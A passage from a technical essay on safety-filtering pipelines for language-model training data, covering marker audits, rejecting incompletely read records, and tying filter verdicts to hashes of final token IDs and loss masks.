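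- The filter reads every marker that the trainer uses.
- The shared parser rejects all 100 records with repeated keys.
- A person has approved all the text that the template adds. This text contains no markers, so the team finds it by subtracting the original messages from the trainer's text.
- The audit detects a fault that the team introduced on purpose, such as halving the filter's length limit.

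The 1,000 records test only the causes the team thought of. The pipeline should therefore keep the same logs for real data and set aside any record the filter did not read completely. An "accept" should count only if the log shows a complete reading, so that empty inputs, server errors and skipped checks cannot pass as clean.

This rule may set aside many harmless records. If the guard model's vocabulary lacks a common emoji, for instance, every record with that emoji will fail. The team could send those records to a second filter with a byte-level tokenizer, which would be safer than making an exception for them.

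### Linking each verdict to the training data

A filter's verdict is useful only if the trainer uses the same data the filter judged. Signed PDFs illustrate the problem. Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues describe the 2020 "Shadow attack", in which someone could change what a signed document displayed while its signature still appeared valid. This was possible because the format lets people append changes to a signed file, and the signature was not firmly tied to the page the signer saw.

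A hash of the stored training file has a similar weakness, because the file can stay the same while a new template or tokenizer changes what the model learns from it. The filter should instead hash the final token IDs and loss mask of each record. The software has to write the IDs in a fixed format first, because joining their digits would turn both [12, 3] and [1, 23] into 123 and give them the same hash.

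The team stores this hash with the verdict, the versions of the filter, template and tokenizer, the filter's threshold, the length limits, and a note of whether the filter read the whole record. The trainer recomputes the hash just before it packs or uses the record, and rejects the record if no stored verdict has the same hash. A match proves that the filter received the same tokens the trainer will use, but not that it classified them correctly. The team still needs to test the finished model for harm that the filter misjudged or that the text does not reveal.

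Hashes also reduce the work after an update. The team processes the old records with the new pipeline, compares the hashes, and reruns the filter only on records whose hashes changed. A new default system message would change almost all the hashes, while a tokenizer update that affects a few rare characters might change only a handful. If the filter changes, the hashes stay the same, and the team has to decide whether the old verdicts are still good enough.

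The team should also repeat the marker audit after every change to the filter, the trainer or a library either one uses. Android's two programs agreed until a programmer fixed an unrelated problem in one of them. Each audit should recheck every disagreement the team has found before, since programmers sometimes reintroduce old bugs.

Some of these steps are routine elsewhere in software or machine learning, others have published tests, and the rest are inferences from other fields. None of the tests described here measured whether all the steps together keep harmful text out of a model.

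| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Strict parsing and rejection of ambiguous input | Established advice in security, with published tests on web requests and PDFs |
| Fixed versions of software, and repeated tests after changes | Established practice in software engineering |
| Passing token numbers on unchanged | Established practice in reinforcement learning |
| Differential testing of parsers and tokenizers | Published tests by Kallus and Smith and by Zhang and Cao |
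| Comparing tokens and masks with the official release | Published test in *Plumbline* |
| Rejecting records that the filter did not read completely | Reasoned from security practice and from filters that report skipped input |
| Judging the decoded final tokens with their mask | Reasoned from how the pipeline works |
| Marker audit and release rule | Reasoned from software testing |
| Linking verdicts to hashes of tokens and masks | Reasoned from signed software and documents |
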